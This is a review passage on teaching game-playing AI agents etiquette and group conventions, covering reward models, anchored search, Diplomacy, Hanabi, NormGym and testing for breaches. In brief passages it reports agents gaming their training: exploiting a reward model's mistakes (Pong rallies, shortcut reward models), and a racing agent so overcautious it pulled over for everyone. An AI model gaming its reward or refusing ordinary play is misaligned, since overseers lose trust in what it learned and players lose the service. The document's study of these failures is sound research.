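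Abramson and colleagues' training method would also need to change. To avoid needing live partners, they replayed the human's recorded behaviour while the agent acted freely. A recorded partner can't get annoyed, retaliate or accept an apology, so the agent would learn nothing about how its manners affect the rest of the game.

### Choosing a jump pad in Bleeding Edge

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, used Bleeding Edge, a commercial console game in which two teams of four fight each other. At the start of a match, each player runs to one of three jump pads that launch players onto different parts of the main island. People use all three, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the same one, so the task tests something like play style.

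The researchers first trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, then trained it further on 300 selected runs. The resulting agent reached one of the three pads 89 per cent of the time and used all three fairly evenly. A program then compared the agent's runs, without any human judgments. It ranked runs to the chosen pad above runs to another pad, runs to any pad above runs that reached none, and fast runs above slow ones.

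A reward model built on the agent's own network predicted over 90 per cent of these comparisons correctly after training on about 100 of them, which the researchers estimate a person could label in under an hour. Models that used random features of the same images did worse, so imitating people seems to have taught the agent things that also help to predict preferences. Etiquette would probably require more than 100 comparisons, because people judging manners would be less consistent than the program, which applied a simple rule without error.

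Training the agent to reach the left pad worked well, but training it to reach the right pad achieved a success rate of only about 40 per cent after a day, although the two tasks look equally hard. The difference came from the cloned agent's habits. Players start from one of four places, two of them on the right, but only 1 per cent of the agent's successful runs to the right pad had begun on that side. When it started there, the agent hardly ever did what the reward model would have rewarded. The researchers fixed this by cloning the 20 per cent of runs that the reward model scored highest before starting reinforcement learning.

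The same thing could easily happen with a courtesy. If the agent never spares a disconnected opponent, no clip of its play shows the better choice, and reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen. The team would have to add clips of people who spare the opponent and train the agent on some of them first.

### Not harming the village

The MineRL BASALT contests came closest to addressing etiquette. The organisers set four Minecraft tasks that are hard to define in code, such as building a beautiful waterfall, and human judges compared videos of the results. Two of the tasks took place in a village, where one was to build a pen and lure two animals into it and the other was to build a house in the local style.

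The instructions for both contests included a request not to harm the village. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) lists the examples given to entrants: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. Like etiquette, this restraint can make the task harder, since the nearest cow may already be in someone's pen. But the organisers wrote it down and explained it, and the villagers are computer-controlled. The contests therefore tested whether agents could follow a stated norm, and only as one part of a larger task.

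Agents trained on preferences did not score especially well. In 2022, the KAIROS team combined imitation with a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Its agent averaged −0.36, about the same as plain behaviour cloning at −0.32. A random agent averaged −1.35, and the better of two human experts averaged 2.43. The winners averaged 0.73 and relied on hand-written scripts and programs that recognised caves and animals. This is weak evidence against preference training, because the organisers allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing on one modest machine for all four tasks, and because the judges called 28 to 44 per cent of the comparisons a draw, depending on the task.

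Most of the published rankings cover the whole task, so an agent could rank well while treating the villagers badly. The judges also answered a separate question about harm. In *BEDD* (2023), Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues released all the answers and advised researchers to check them against the random agent, which should do badly on every question except which agent caused the least harm, because random key presses seldom lead to stealing animals from a pen. An agent trained on the harm question alone might learn to stand still, like the version of Sophy that pulled over to let everyone pass. Judges would also need to answer whether the agent was trying to do the task.

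*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reward model built by one team, NotYourRL, predicted more than 80 per cent of preferences on every task, yet training on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team left that agent out of its final entry. For lack of time, it had used automatic labels that always ranked human clips above the agent's, and ranked the agent's clips above random play and later clips above earlier ones. A model can get most of these right by recognising smooth movement, without learning anything about waterfalls or villages. Human judgments would probably have helped, as the contest's organisers suggest, but a model can take a similar shortcut with those too. If polite players in the sample also happen to drive smoothly, the model may learn to reward smooth driving.

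### Language models instead of judges

Human judges are slow, so several teams have given part of the work to language models. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 choose the weights in a hand-written reward for a racing agent. After each round of training, o3 received a short table of statistics, such as how often the car finished a lap or left the track, and proposed new weights. The success rate rose from 12.4 to 73.6 per cent after one round of feedback and reached 80.4 per cent after five. When a human expert chose the weights using the same kind of table, the success rate peaked at 93.6 per cent in the fourth round, then fell to 26 per cent in the fifth after another change of weights.

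This tested only task success, and neither o3 nor the expert watched any driving. Such a system can account for a norm only if someone has already chosen a statistic for it. For example, o3 can't take taps into account if the table doesn't count them.

The system Ma and colleagues built for Gran Turismo avoids this limit because GPT-4.1 compares agents partly from video. A language model has also been trained on many players' forum complaints, so it might recognise some norms that a contractor wouldn't. But because it learned those norms from written descriptions, it is least likely to help with norms that nobody has described.

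### When judges disagree

Suppose an agent accidentally knocks a rival wide and gains a place. Judges see three responses. In X the agent drives on and leaves the matter to the stewards, in Y it gives the place back, and in Z it retires from the race. Of the judges, 60 per cent rank them X, Y, Z, and the other 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X. If the team collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the results are:

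| Pair | Judges' choice |
|---|---|
| X against Y | 60% choose X |
| X against Z | 60% choose X |
| Y against Z | 100% choose Y |

X wins both its comparisons, and most judges like it best. But a reward model has to give each response a single score. The best-fitting scores under the Bradley–Terry formula are about 0.31 for Y, 0 for X and −1.24 for Z, so an agent trained on them chooses Y and gives the place back. The model also predicts that 58 per cent of judges will prefer Y to X, when only 40 per cent do.

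This happens because the fit depends on the share of its comparisons that each response wins overall. Y wins 70 per cent, X 60 per cent and Z 20 per cent. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that this holds generally, and that the method ranks options as the Borda count, a voting rule, would. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the training data, such as which community a judge belongs to.

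Y may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the team didn't decide to compromise. If they had left out the clips of cars retiring, X would have come first by about 0.41. No driver would want the agent to copy retiring, yet including those clips changed which of the other two responses it learns. The choice of clips can therefore settle a disagreement between players without anyone on the team noticing that the players disagreed.

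The simplest remedy is again conditioning, which here means recording each judge's group and giving it to the reward model as an input. When the team doesn't know what divides the judges, it can train a model to predict a range of scores for each clip, following Siththaranjan and colleagues, and look at the clips with the widest ranges. People then have to decide what the agent should do in those cases.

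### Context outside the clip

A one-second clip of a car pushing another off the track doesn't show what happened before or after. The other driver may have done the same thing a lap earlier, or the first driver may be about to slow down and give the place back. Christiano and colleagues told their judges to ignore how the agent got into a situation and judge only what they saw. That makes sense for Atari, where having more lives left doesn't mean a player is playing better at that moment. For etiquette, the same instruction would exclude much of what people base their verdicts on.

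Christiano and colleagues found that a longer clip taught the model more than a short one, but less per frame. They also found that once judges had understood the situation, judging time rose roughly in line with clip length. If a judge watches two 20-second clips one after the other, 1,000 pairs take over 11 hours. It saves time to use short clips for simple cases and keep long ones for contact between players, starting before the encounter and ending well after it. A caption can supply what no clip would show, such as a truce agreed in chat.

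The reward model needs the same information as the judge. In the Atari experiments it received only the last four frames, so it could not have distinguished retaliation from an unprovoked attack, however accurate the judgments were. If judges excuse half of all pushes because of information the model doesn't receive, the model can only learn to rate every push as half acceptable. A network with a memory, like the one Abramson and colleagues used, can take earlier events into account, but the team still has to include the chat in its input.

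Even judges who see a whole session may focus on immediate events. Abramson and colleagues warn that people may mark only immediate progress, producing an agent that avoids a step backwards even when it leads to the goal. Giving back a place is such a step. A separate verdict by the players at the end of the match could credit such acts.

### Judges who reward winning or spectacle

A rude act often succeeds, and judges may reward the success. Suppose they value gaining a place at 2 points and a tap on another car at minus 1. A clip in which the driver gains the place by tapping then scores 1, and one in which the driver stays politely behind scores 0. The formula gives the tap a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, so the agent learns to tap even though the judges dislike it. If both clips end with the place gained, the clean pass scores 2 and the tap scores 1, so the clean pass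 wins 73 per cent of the time.

To keep the outcome from swaying judges, teams can pair clips that end the same way, or stop both clips before the outcome is clear. They can control for spectacle in the same way, by showing two equally daring dives down the inside of a corner, only one of which leaves the other car room. Judges could also watch from the other driver's viewpoint, which might make them less forgiving.

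The problem partly returns in training because the reward model adds up everything that happens, so an agent can still make up for a tap by gaining two places. A team that doesn't want agents to make this trade should train a separate model on the question about manners and give it a large weight, or reject any agent that scores below a minimum on it. The BASALT form, which has a separate question about harm, would be a reasonable starting point.

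### Training too hard against the reward model

Researchers call it over-optimisation when training exploits a reward model's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips. Sophy's team had a similar problem with its hand-written rules for assigning blame.

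The main remedy is to keep collecting judgments as the agent changes, so that people see its new tricks. Abramson and colleagues tried this on a single task, building towers. They trained an agent on judgments of 55,000 sessions, collected 66,000 more with the improved agent and trained again. The second agent did better than both the first agent and people. *SP3O* (2026) removes the reward model. Its method repeatedly samples play, gets comparisons of short segments and updates the policy directly from them. The agent then has no separate model to exploit, but its training still depends on what the judges can see in the segments.

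Designers can also penalise the agent for moving too far from a cloned policy. For a single decision, the standard penalty leads to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the cloned policy taps on 2 per cent of occasions, and the reward model wrongly scores a tap 1 point above a clean pass. With β at 1, the agent taps on about 5 per cent of occasions. With β at 0.25 it taps on 53 per cent, and with no penalty on all of them. The penalty limits the damage from a mistake, but it also holds back correct lessons. If the model rightly scores the tap 1 point below the clean pass, a β of 1 only reduces tapping from 2 to about 0.7 per cent. Jelley and colleagues found that they didn't need the penalty, probably because they retrained only the last layer of the network.

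Relying on new judgments can cause an agent to lose a norm it has learned. As the agent becomes more polite, its recent play contains fewer rude acts for judges to reject. In the Atari experiments, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons. With a system like that, clips of a rude act such as tapping would eventually drop out of the training data, the reward model could stop penalizing it, and the agent might start doing it again. To prevent this, a team can permanently keep comparisons from situations where the norm applies and mix some of them into every round of training.

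## Adopting the conventions of an existing group

An agent that practises only with copies of itself can become very strong and still be a poor partner for people. When players have to coordinate, several conventions may work equally well. Self-play settles on one more or less by chance, and the people the agent later joins may use another. This problem hardly matters in a two-player contest such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because fully successful self-play produces a policy that doesn't lose on average to anyone.

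### How self-play picks the wrong convention

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) trained 20 groups of agents from scratch in a simple traffic game. In each game, ten agents move around a grid and see only what is near them. They earn 1 point for each goal they reach and lose 5 for hitting another agent. Some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well in their own group but badly in a group that drove on the other side.

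A second game has far more possible conventions. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. Any three different symbols can stand for the landmarks, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Two agents trained separately will almost never learn the same one.

The problem also appears in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players can make little progress without help from others, though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal through their moves, for example by ordering a unit to support a neighbour's attack. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, an agent trained on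 human data lost heavily in a group of DORAs, but a single DORA among agents trained on human data did no better than average.

### Adding a few observations of the group

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy is to add a few recorded actions from the group to ordinary self-play. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, each agent tries to maximise

expected reward + λ × Σ ln π(a | s)

The sum covers the recorded examples, each pairing a situation *s* with the action *a* that a group member took in it. π(a | s) is the probability the agent's policy gives that action, and λ sets how much the examples count.

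A few examples can be enough because the agent learns to drive through self-play and needs the examples only to tell which workable convention the group uses. Suppose drivers keep to their group's side 95 per cent of the time. Seeing one car on the left is then 19 times as likely in a group that drives on the left as in one that drives on the right, and seeing two is 361 times as likely. A clone would also have to learn how to steer, avoid collisions and find its goal from the same two examples.

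In the traffic game, 20 examples, two from each of the ten agents, were enough to guide training to the group's convention. Cloning alone failed with so few. In the language game, cloning worked for the speaker, who only has to match three landmarks to three symbols, but failed badly for the listener, who has to find the way from any position. The combined method worked for both with relatively few examples.

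The researchers also prove a limited guarantee for games in which following a convention earns a higher reward the more closely one's partner follows it. If agents start from the recorded actions and then take turns adopting the best reply to each other, these examples never make them less likely to reach the group's convention, and some make it more likely. The guarantee holds because the examples set only the starting point. Permanently fixing an agent's action can instead prevent agreement. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally they all end up on A or all on B, but if a designer forces one agent always to choose A, the other four may settle on B.

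The third test used a convention that self-play rarely finds. Two agents can collect plants worth 1 point each, or step on a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Early in training neither agent hunts reliably, so both learn to collect plants, and none of the ordinary self-play runs ended with joint hunting. With a moderate number of examples from agents that hunted, the new agents often learned to hunt too. They did better with a hunting partner than two ordinary agents that had trained together did with each other.

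This goes beyond choosing a side of the road, because the agents learned to rely on a partner. But hunting is in the agent's own interest once the partner hunts, and Lerer and Peysakhovich say they considered only situations where agents have no incentive to deviate from cooperation. The agents' partners were also programs that had settled on one convention, which makes them much easier to join than a group of people with different habits.

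### Learning from actions without their situations

It can be hard to record both what people did and the situation they were in. A French driver in England can see that cars keep left without knowing what each driver saw. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) adds a large set of actions recorded without their situations, which it calls unpaired data. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the group's actions from the agent's. The agent trains to make its actions hard to distinguish from the group's, and so learns to use each action about as often as the group does.

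This narrows down the possible conventions. With ten situations and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. If the group uses the first action in exactly five of the ten situations, 252 policies fit. If it uses that action in only one situation, ten policies fit, and a single example pairing the action with its situation identifies the right one.

In one test, a speaker guided another agent to a hidden target using messages of 128 numbers. Tucker and colleagues supplied 4,096 unpaired messages and up to six paired examples. With fewer than two paired examples, the new agents couldn't work out which message went with which position. With two to four, they cooperated significantly better with existing agents than agents trained by Lerer and Peysakhovich's method did. The researchers found a similar pattern in an image-coding task and a lever-pulling game. In each test, at some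 number of paired examples, their method did as well as the others did with twice as many.

Unpaired data is less useful for etiquette, which depends on the occasion. If players in the records hold their fire 1 per cent of the time, an agent can match that figure by holding fire at random. It needs paired examples to learn that people hold fire when an opponent has disconnected. A small unpaired sample can also do harm by restricting the agent to the few actions in it. Tucker and colleagues also warn that somebody could use the discriminator to target people who don't behave like the majority.

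### Searching for good moves close to human ones

Another approach starts from a policy cloned from human games, known as the anchor, and searches for better moves without straying too far from it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method of this kind called piKL. It chooses each action with a probability given by

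P(action) ∝ human probability × exp(Q / λ)

where Q is the value that the search estimates for the action. This is the formula that limits how far training on a reward model can move an agent from a cloned policy, with Q in place of the reward model's score and λ in place of β. A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, while a small one lets it pursue value.

Suppose two players reach a narrow gap at the same time. People in this position yield 70 per cent of the time, and the search assigns a value of 1.0 to yielding and 1.5 to pushing through. When λ is 1, yielding has a weight of 0.7 × exp(1.0), or about 1.90, and pushing through has one of 0.3 × exp(1.5), or about 1.34. The agent therefore yields 1.90 / (1.90 + 1.34), or about 59 per cent of the time.

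Now suppose there is a convention that slow drivers move left to let the leader past, and 95 per cent of them follow it. The leader expects this, so moving left is worth 1.0 and moving right only 0.2.

| | Agent yields at the gap | Agent moves left |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 95% |
| Agent, λ = 10 | 69% | 95% |
| Agent, λ = 1 | 59% | 98% |
| Agent, λ = 0.1 | 1.5% | over 99.9% |

Lowering λ makes the agent follow the convention more reliably but almost eliminates the courtesy. Following the convention benefits the agent once other people follow it too, so the search and the anchor favour the same action. They favour opposing actions in the case of the courtesy.

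A stronger human norm helps only up to a point. Even if 99 per cent of people yielded, the agent would yield only about 40 per cent of the time at a λ of 0.1. Punishment can have a larger effect, provided the search predicts it. If retaliation reduced the average value of pushing through from 1.5 to 0.7, the agent would yield 98 per cent of the time at the same λ, even if only 70 per cent of people did.

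A moderate anchor can make an agent both stronger and more humanlike. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made their chess model Maia worse at predicting human moves, but Jacob and colleagues got the opposite result by keeping the search closer to Maia's choices. Maia alone matched 53.2 per cent of moves by players rated 1900. Adding search raised this to 54.3 per cent with a well-chosen anchor strength, but lowered it to 52.4 per cent when the anchor was too weak. At some settings, Maia with search also won more than 90 per cent of its games against Maia alone. The researchers did not test the combined program against people.

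### Diplodocus and the human Diplomacy players

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of this idea with people. Its agent, Diplodocus, uses the anchor both during self-play and in the search during a game. It models each player's λ as coming from a range of values, because some people play by habit and others calculate more.

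When Diplodocus plans a turn, these values run from 0.0001 to 0.1, but it chooses its own move with λ at 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses higher values to make its openings more varied and human. At 0.0001, the anchor barely restrains the agent's choice. Suppose people choose the better of two possible moves only once in 1,000 games because they consider it rude. If that move raises the agent's expected score by just 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula multiplies its relative weight by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the agent plays it 96 per cent of the time.

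Diplodocus fits in mainly because it predicts people well and has practised with players who behave like them. Its search also considers only the moves its trained network rates most likely, which probably rules out some very strange play. None of this ensures that the agent will observe a courtesy when doing so would lose it points.

Keeping the anchor throughout training seems to matter. Bakhtin and colleagues compared agents in games among a varied population of AI players, where an average player would score about 14 per cent. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent. An agent that began as a clone of human players and then trained by self-play without an anchor scored 15 per cent, and DORA scored 13. The agents without an anchor also became worse at predicting human moves as training continued.

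The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The researchers entered Diplodocus, DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to do as well as possible against a clone of human players.

| Agent (50 games each) | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
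|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the λ values used in training. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength, and includes only participants who played at least five games. The results show that Diplodocus can play at the level of experts among people it has never met, while DORA, which had no human data, could not. The margins of error are about 4 percentage points for the first three agents, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot.

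Three experts also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played in them. Each most wanted to cooperate with one of the two versions of Diplodocus, but they disagreed about which. One thought Diplodocus-High was "very much in it for itself". Another praised it for leaving weak allies alone when it could easily have taken their territory.

That kind of restraint can lower a player's score under the tournament's rules, which divide the square of a player's supply centres (the key territories) by the sum of everyone's squares. If four players have 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres, one of the leaders scores 100/300, or 33 per cent. Taking a centre from the weakest player would raise that to 121/310, or 39 per cent. But keeping an ally in the game may be worth more than the extra centre, so the expert may have seen good strategy rather than courtesy. The experts' comments on DORA suggest what an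 agent fails to learn when it trains only with copies of itself. One noted that it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness, and another that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it.

The tournament was anonymous, so a player who felt betrayed by Diplodocus could retaliate in the same game but couldn't refuse to ally with it in the next. In a regular group of friends, bad manners could also hurt Diplodocus in later games, but it would have to learn to take those games into account.

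### Playing Hanabi with strangers

Hanabi is a better test of conventions alone because all players share one score. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. If both players know the convention, a hint about a card's colour or number can also mean, for example, "play this card now".

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called piKL3 using about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. They first used anchored search to build models of human players at different skill levels, then trained an agent to play well with these models while staying close to human moves. They also added a search during play to catch serious mistakes. For comparison, they trained a simpler agent to score as highly as possible with a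 plain clone, as Micah Carroll and colleagues had done in the cooking game Overcooked.

The researchers recruited 56 players, and each played one game with a human expert, one with the simpler agent and one with piKL3. Nobody could chat or practise together beforehand. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three wrong plays gets zero.

| Players | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
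|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents were better partners than human experts for the group as a whole, but much worse than human experts when the partner was an expert. Experts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, and many play on other websites, so the training games probably contained too little of their play. An agent can learn the habits of the general public and still fail to fit into a particular club, so designers need records from the group that the agent will join.

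The simpler agent had averaged 23.2 points with the clone it trained with, far more than it managed with people. An agent can learn to exploit a clone's peculiarities, and may then make moves that puzzle a human partner. In a second experiment, where experts played repeatedly with both agents, piKL3 averaged 22.2 points and achieved perfect scores in 32 per cent of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23 per cent for the simpler agent. Neither difference quite reached the usual standard of statistical significance. These results measure only scores, and people may still dislike a partner with whom they score well.

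### Learning from what the group punishes

In the narrow-gap example, punishment made the agent yield even with a very weak anchor. Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learn what their group punishes. Each agent trains a classifier on a public record of "sanctioning opportunities", including those in which nobody punished anyone. The classifier predicts whether the group would disapprove of the behaviour the agent observes.

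An agent can punish another by zapping it, which freezes the victim for a while. A second zap soon afterwards takes 10 points from the victim. In most of the experiments, agents earned a small bonus for zapping when their classifier predicted disapproval and lost twice as much for zapping when it didn't. They got no direct reward for good conduct, but could learn to behave well to avoid being zapped.

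The researchers tested this in a game about growing berries of three colours. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster that colour grows, so everybody gains if the group plants mostly one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. The game therefore combines a convention (which colour to plant) with something closer to etiquette (doing one's share of the work).

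Groups with the classifier were more likely to concentrate on one colour, and they earned more on average, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. They zapped each other at least as often, so the gain came from punishing different behaviour. However, some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early on and zapped those who did no work, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as acceptable, which reinforced the pattern. The same mechanism could preserve a bad norm among people.

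The classifiers also had to stop learning at a fixed point. When they kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. This may be because the classifier, like a reward model trained only on recent comparisons, forgets what to punish once agents stop misbehaving. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than those without a classifier but worse than those with the full public record.

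The agents discussed so far were forming norms together, but a newcomer to an established group has to work out norms that the others already know.

### Newcomers and arbitrary norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can adopt a group's conventions. The model plays a newcomer who enters a simulated place, such as a café or clothing shop, with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Five to nine scripted characters follow a norm that the newcomer isn't told, though at least one of them sometimes breaks it. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X for one step, and the newcomer also loses reward when it breaks the norm itself.

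There are 50 norms, all deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training. They fall into four families: where people may go, how or when they may move, how they queue and how they share things like seats. For example, everybody might have to use a particular exit or queue in a zigzag. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down what it currently believes the norm to be as it goes. The researchers then test it in new situations without letting it revise that belief. To succeed, it must complete both goals without ever breaking the norm, even though the shortest route always breaks it.

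| Newcomer | Success, same layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The result for people covers 25 of the norms and uses the best performance on each, so it is higher than a typical person would achieve. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's results with and without being told the norm is more informative. Its success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out what the norm was. It also took a longer route to follow a norm it had learned, though a few extra steps matter less than losing a race.

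Ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse. Li and colleagues trained separate agents from scratch for each norm, with a million steps of practice and a penalty for every breach. The better of the two designs succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time in its training layout and 2 per cent in a new one.

The language models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs improved less when they saw somebody else get a red X, and hardly at all when they saw others behave acceptably. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it mustn't move within six squares of anybody from another social group. It saw other characters make 173 such moves without punishment, but revised this belief only after receiving a red X itself. The human participants more often reported learning by watching others, or from both watching others and making mistakes themselves.

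GPT-5.6 Sol rarely seemed to confuse a habit with a norm. The researchers retested it on eight norms it had followed perfectly, this time giving all the other characters the same extra habit, which nobody enforced. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm.

Extra training has not yet solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other characters' actions broke the norm. Its success rate on unfamiliar norms from the same family rose from zero to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might benefit more.

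An agent that has to break a norm to learn it will annoy people. Norms are also harder to learn in real groups than in NormGym, where punishments are public, immediate and consistent. A racing driver may get no warning after a rude pass and only later find that nobody wants to race with them. An agent in that position would have little evidence linking the refusals to the pass.

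## Testing whether an agent keeps the norm

Players who stop joining the rude racing agent's races rarely explain why, so its designers may not learn that it is rude unless they look for breaches themselves. The most direct test is to put the agent in situations where the norm applies and count how often it breaks the norm. Designers can also ask people whether the agent seems human or whether they enjoyed playing with it, or measure how long people keep playing, but a rude agent can still do well on these three measures.

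### Counting breaches per occasion

Breach counts can mislead when agents have different numbers of occasions to break a norm. Suppose one racing agent breaks a norm on four of 40 occasions in a month of test races, and another on 12 of 400. The first has fewer breaches but looks worse mannered, because its breach rate is 10 per cent and the other's is 3 per cent. It may have had few occasions because it spent most of its races alone at the front.

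Forty occasions are too few for a firm verdict. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the first agent's true rate could be from about 3 to 24 per cent, and the second agent's from about 1.6 to 5.2 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the team should test the first agent further before rejecting it.

An agent that never breaks the norm in testing may still break it occasionally. If it breaks the norm with probability *p* on each occasion, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no breach in 300 occasions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.01, so after 300 occasions without a breach, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, a million occasions in the finished game would produce about 10,000 breaches. To bring this upper limit down to 0.1 per cent, the team needs about 3,000 occasions without a breach.

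Occasions from the same race are not independent, because an agent that has found a trick against one opponent may use it at every corner. Suppose the 300 occasions come from 30 races with ten occasions each, and the correlation between occasions in the same race is 0.2. A standard correction gives

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 107

so the test is worth only about 107 independent occasions, and the clean record allows a true rate of up to 2.8 per cent. More races with fewer occasions in each would give a better test.

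Counting the matches an agent finishes without a breach has a similar problem, because the result depends on how many occasions to break the norm arise in each match. Li and colleagues scored NormGym this way. An agent that keeps the norm 97 per cent of the time will get through 97 per cent of matches with one such occasion, but only 74 per cent of matches with ten.

### Staging the occasions

Before anyone sees results, the team should write down what counts as an occasion for the norm and what counts as a breach. In a racing game, an occasion might be any moment when another car is alongside at the entry to a corner and contact would gain the agent a place. Two people then label the same replays separately. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague, and the breach rate will depend on who counts.

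Some situations come up so rarely that testing them in ordinary matches would take too long. In the invented shooter, players got a clear shot at a disconnected opponent 50 times in 10,000 matches, so collecting 300 cases would take about 60,000 matches. A tester can instead load a saved moment and let the agent play on from it. The saved moments should vary in map, distance and surroundings, or the agent may respond to some quirk of the setup. Testers can check for this by comparing the staged results with cases from ordinary matches.

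Testers should also vary what the agent has to gain. Suppose a racing agent taps a rival's car on one of 200 occasions when little is at stake, and on 15 of 100 when the tap would win the race. The combined rate of 5.3 per cent describes neither situation, and the testers could lower it by adding more low-stakes occasions. It is better to report the two rates separately.

Testers should stage some scenes where the norm seems to apply but doesn't. For each scene with a disconnected opponent, they can make a copy in which the opponent is standing still in ambush. An agent that spares both has only learned not to shoot people who stand still. The team therefore needs to measure needless restraint as well as breaches. The version of Sophy that pulled over to let everyone pass would have committed very few breaches despite being far too cautious. The team should also count how often the norm applies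 in ordinary matches, in case the agent is avoiding other players.

Finally, people should play the same scenes without knowing what the test is for, so that the team can judge whether the agent's rate is good or bad. In the invented shooter, players shot on five of the 50 occasions (10 per cent), so an agent that shot on 2 per cent would break the norm less often than they did.

### Rude, weak and exploitative partners

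An agent that behaves well with polite, skilled partners may not do so with others. In a racing game, for example, testers can drive rudely and tap the agent's car early in the race, then see what it does when it gets a chance to retaliate. Some communities accept retaliation and others don't, so stewards or regular players have to decide whether it breaks the norm.

The agent also needs testing against beginners, who hesitate and block the road by accident. It may take advantage of this in ways that no experienced opponent would allow. The agent's breach rate against beginners needs its own column in the results, because beginners are most likely to give up the game after a bad experience.

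Other testers should try to exploit the agent's politeness. Suppose a driver who dives for every gap gains a place on 30 per cent of attempts against people and on 80 per cent against the agent. Such an agent may never commit a foul, but players will soon learn to bully it. Sophy's team built a test of this kind after Yamanaka's pass.

These tests cover only norms that somebody has defined. To find others, the team needs people to play with the agent or watch it without a checklist, as the stewards who objected to early versions of Sophy did. Asking them, for example, "Did it do anything you would complain about?" may reveal a norm that the team can add to the staged tests.

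### Does it look human?

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a person from a machine. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin et al., 2021) mentions several versions for video games, including the BotPrize contests in the shooter Unreal Tournament, where judges played against a mix of people and bots and had to decide which were which. In 2012, two bots reached a "humanness" rating of about 52 per cent, according to the University of Texas at Austin, whose researchers built one of them. The human players averaged about 40 per cent, so judges took these bots for people more often than they did actual people.

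The Texas researchers noticed that people hold grudges and will chase a particular enemy even when it does them no good, so they made their bot do the same. This may well have helped it pass for human, but most players wouldn't call it good manners. A test of human-likeness rewards an agent for copying people's faults as well as their courtesies. If people break a norm 10 per cent of the time, an agent that never breaks it is less like them than one that breaks it equally often.

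Turing tests with human judges are also too slow and expensive to repeat throughout training. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict whether people would find a character's movements through a 3D game humanlike. The best classifiers were good at telling people from agents but could not reliably predict which of two agents people would find more human. Using such a classifier as a reward would also risk over-optimisation.

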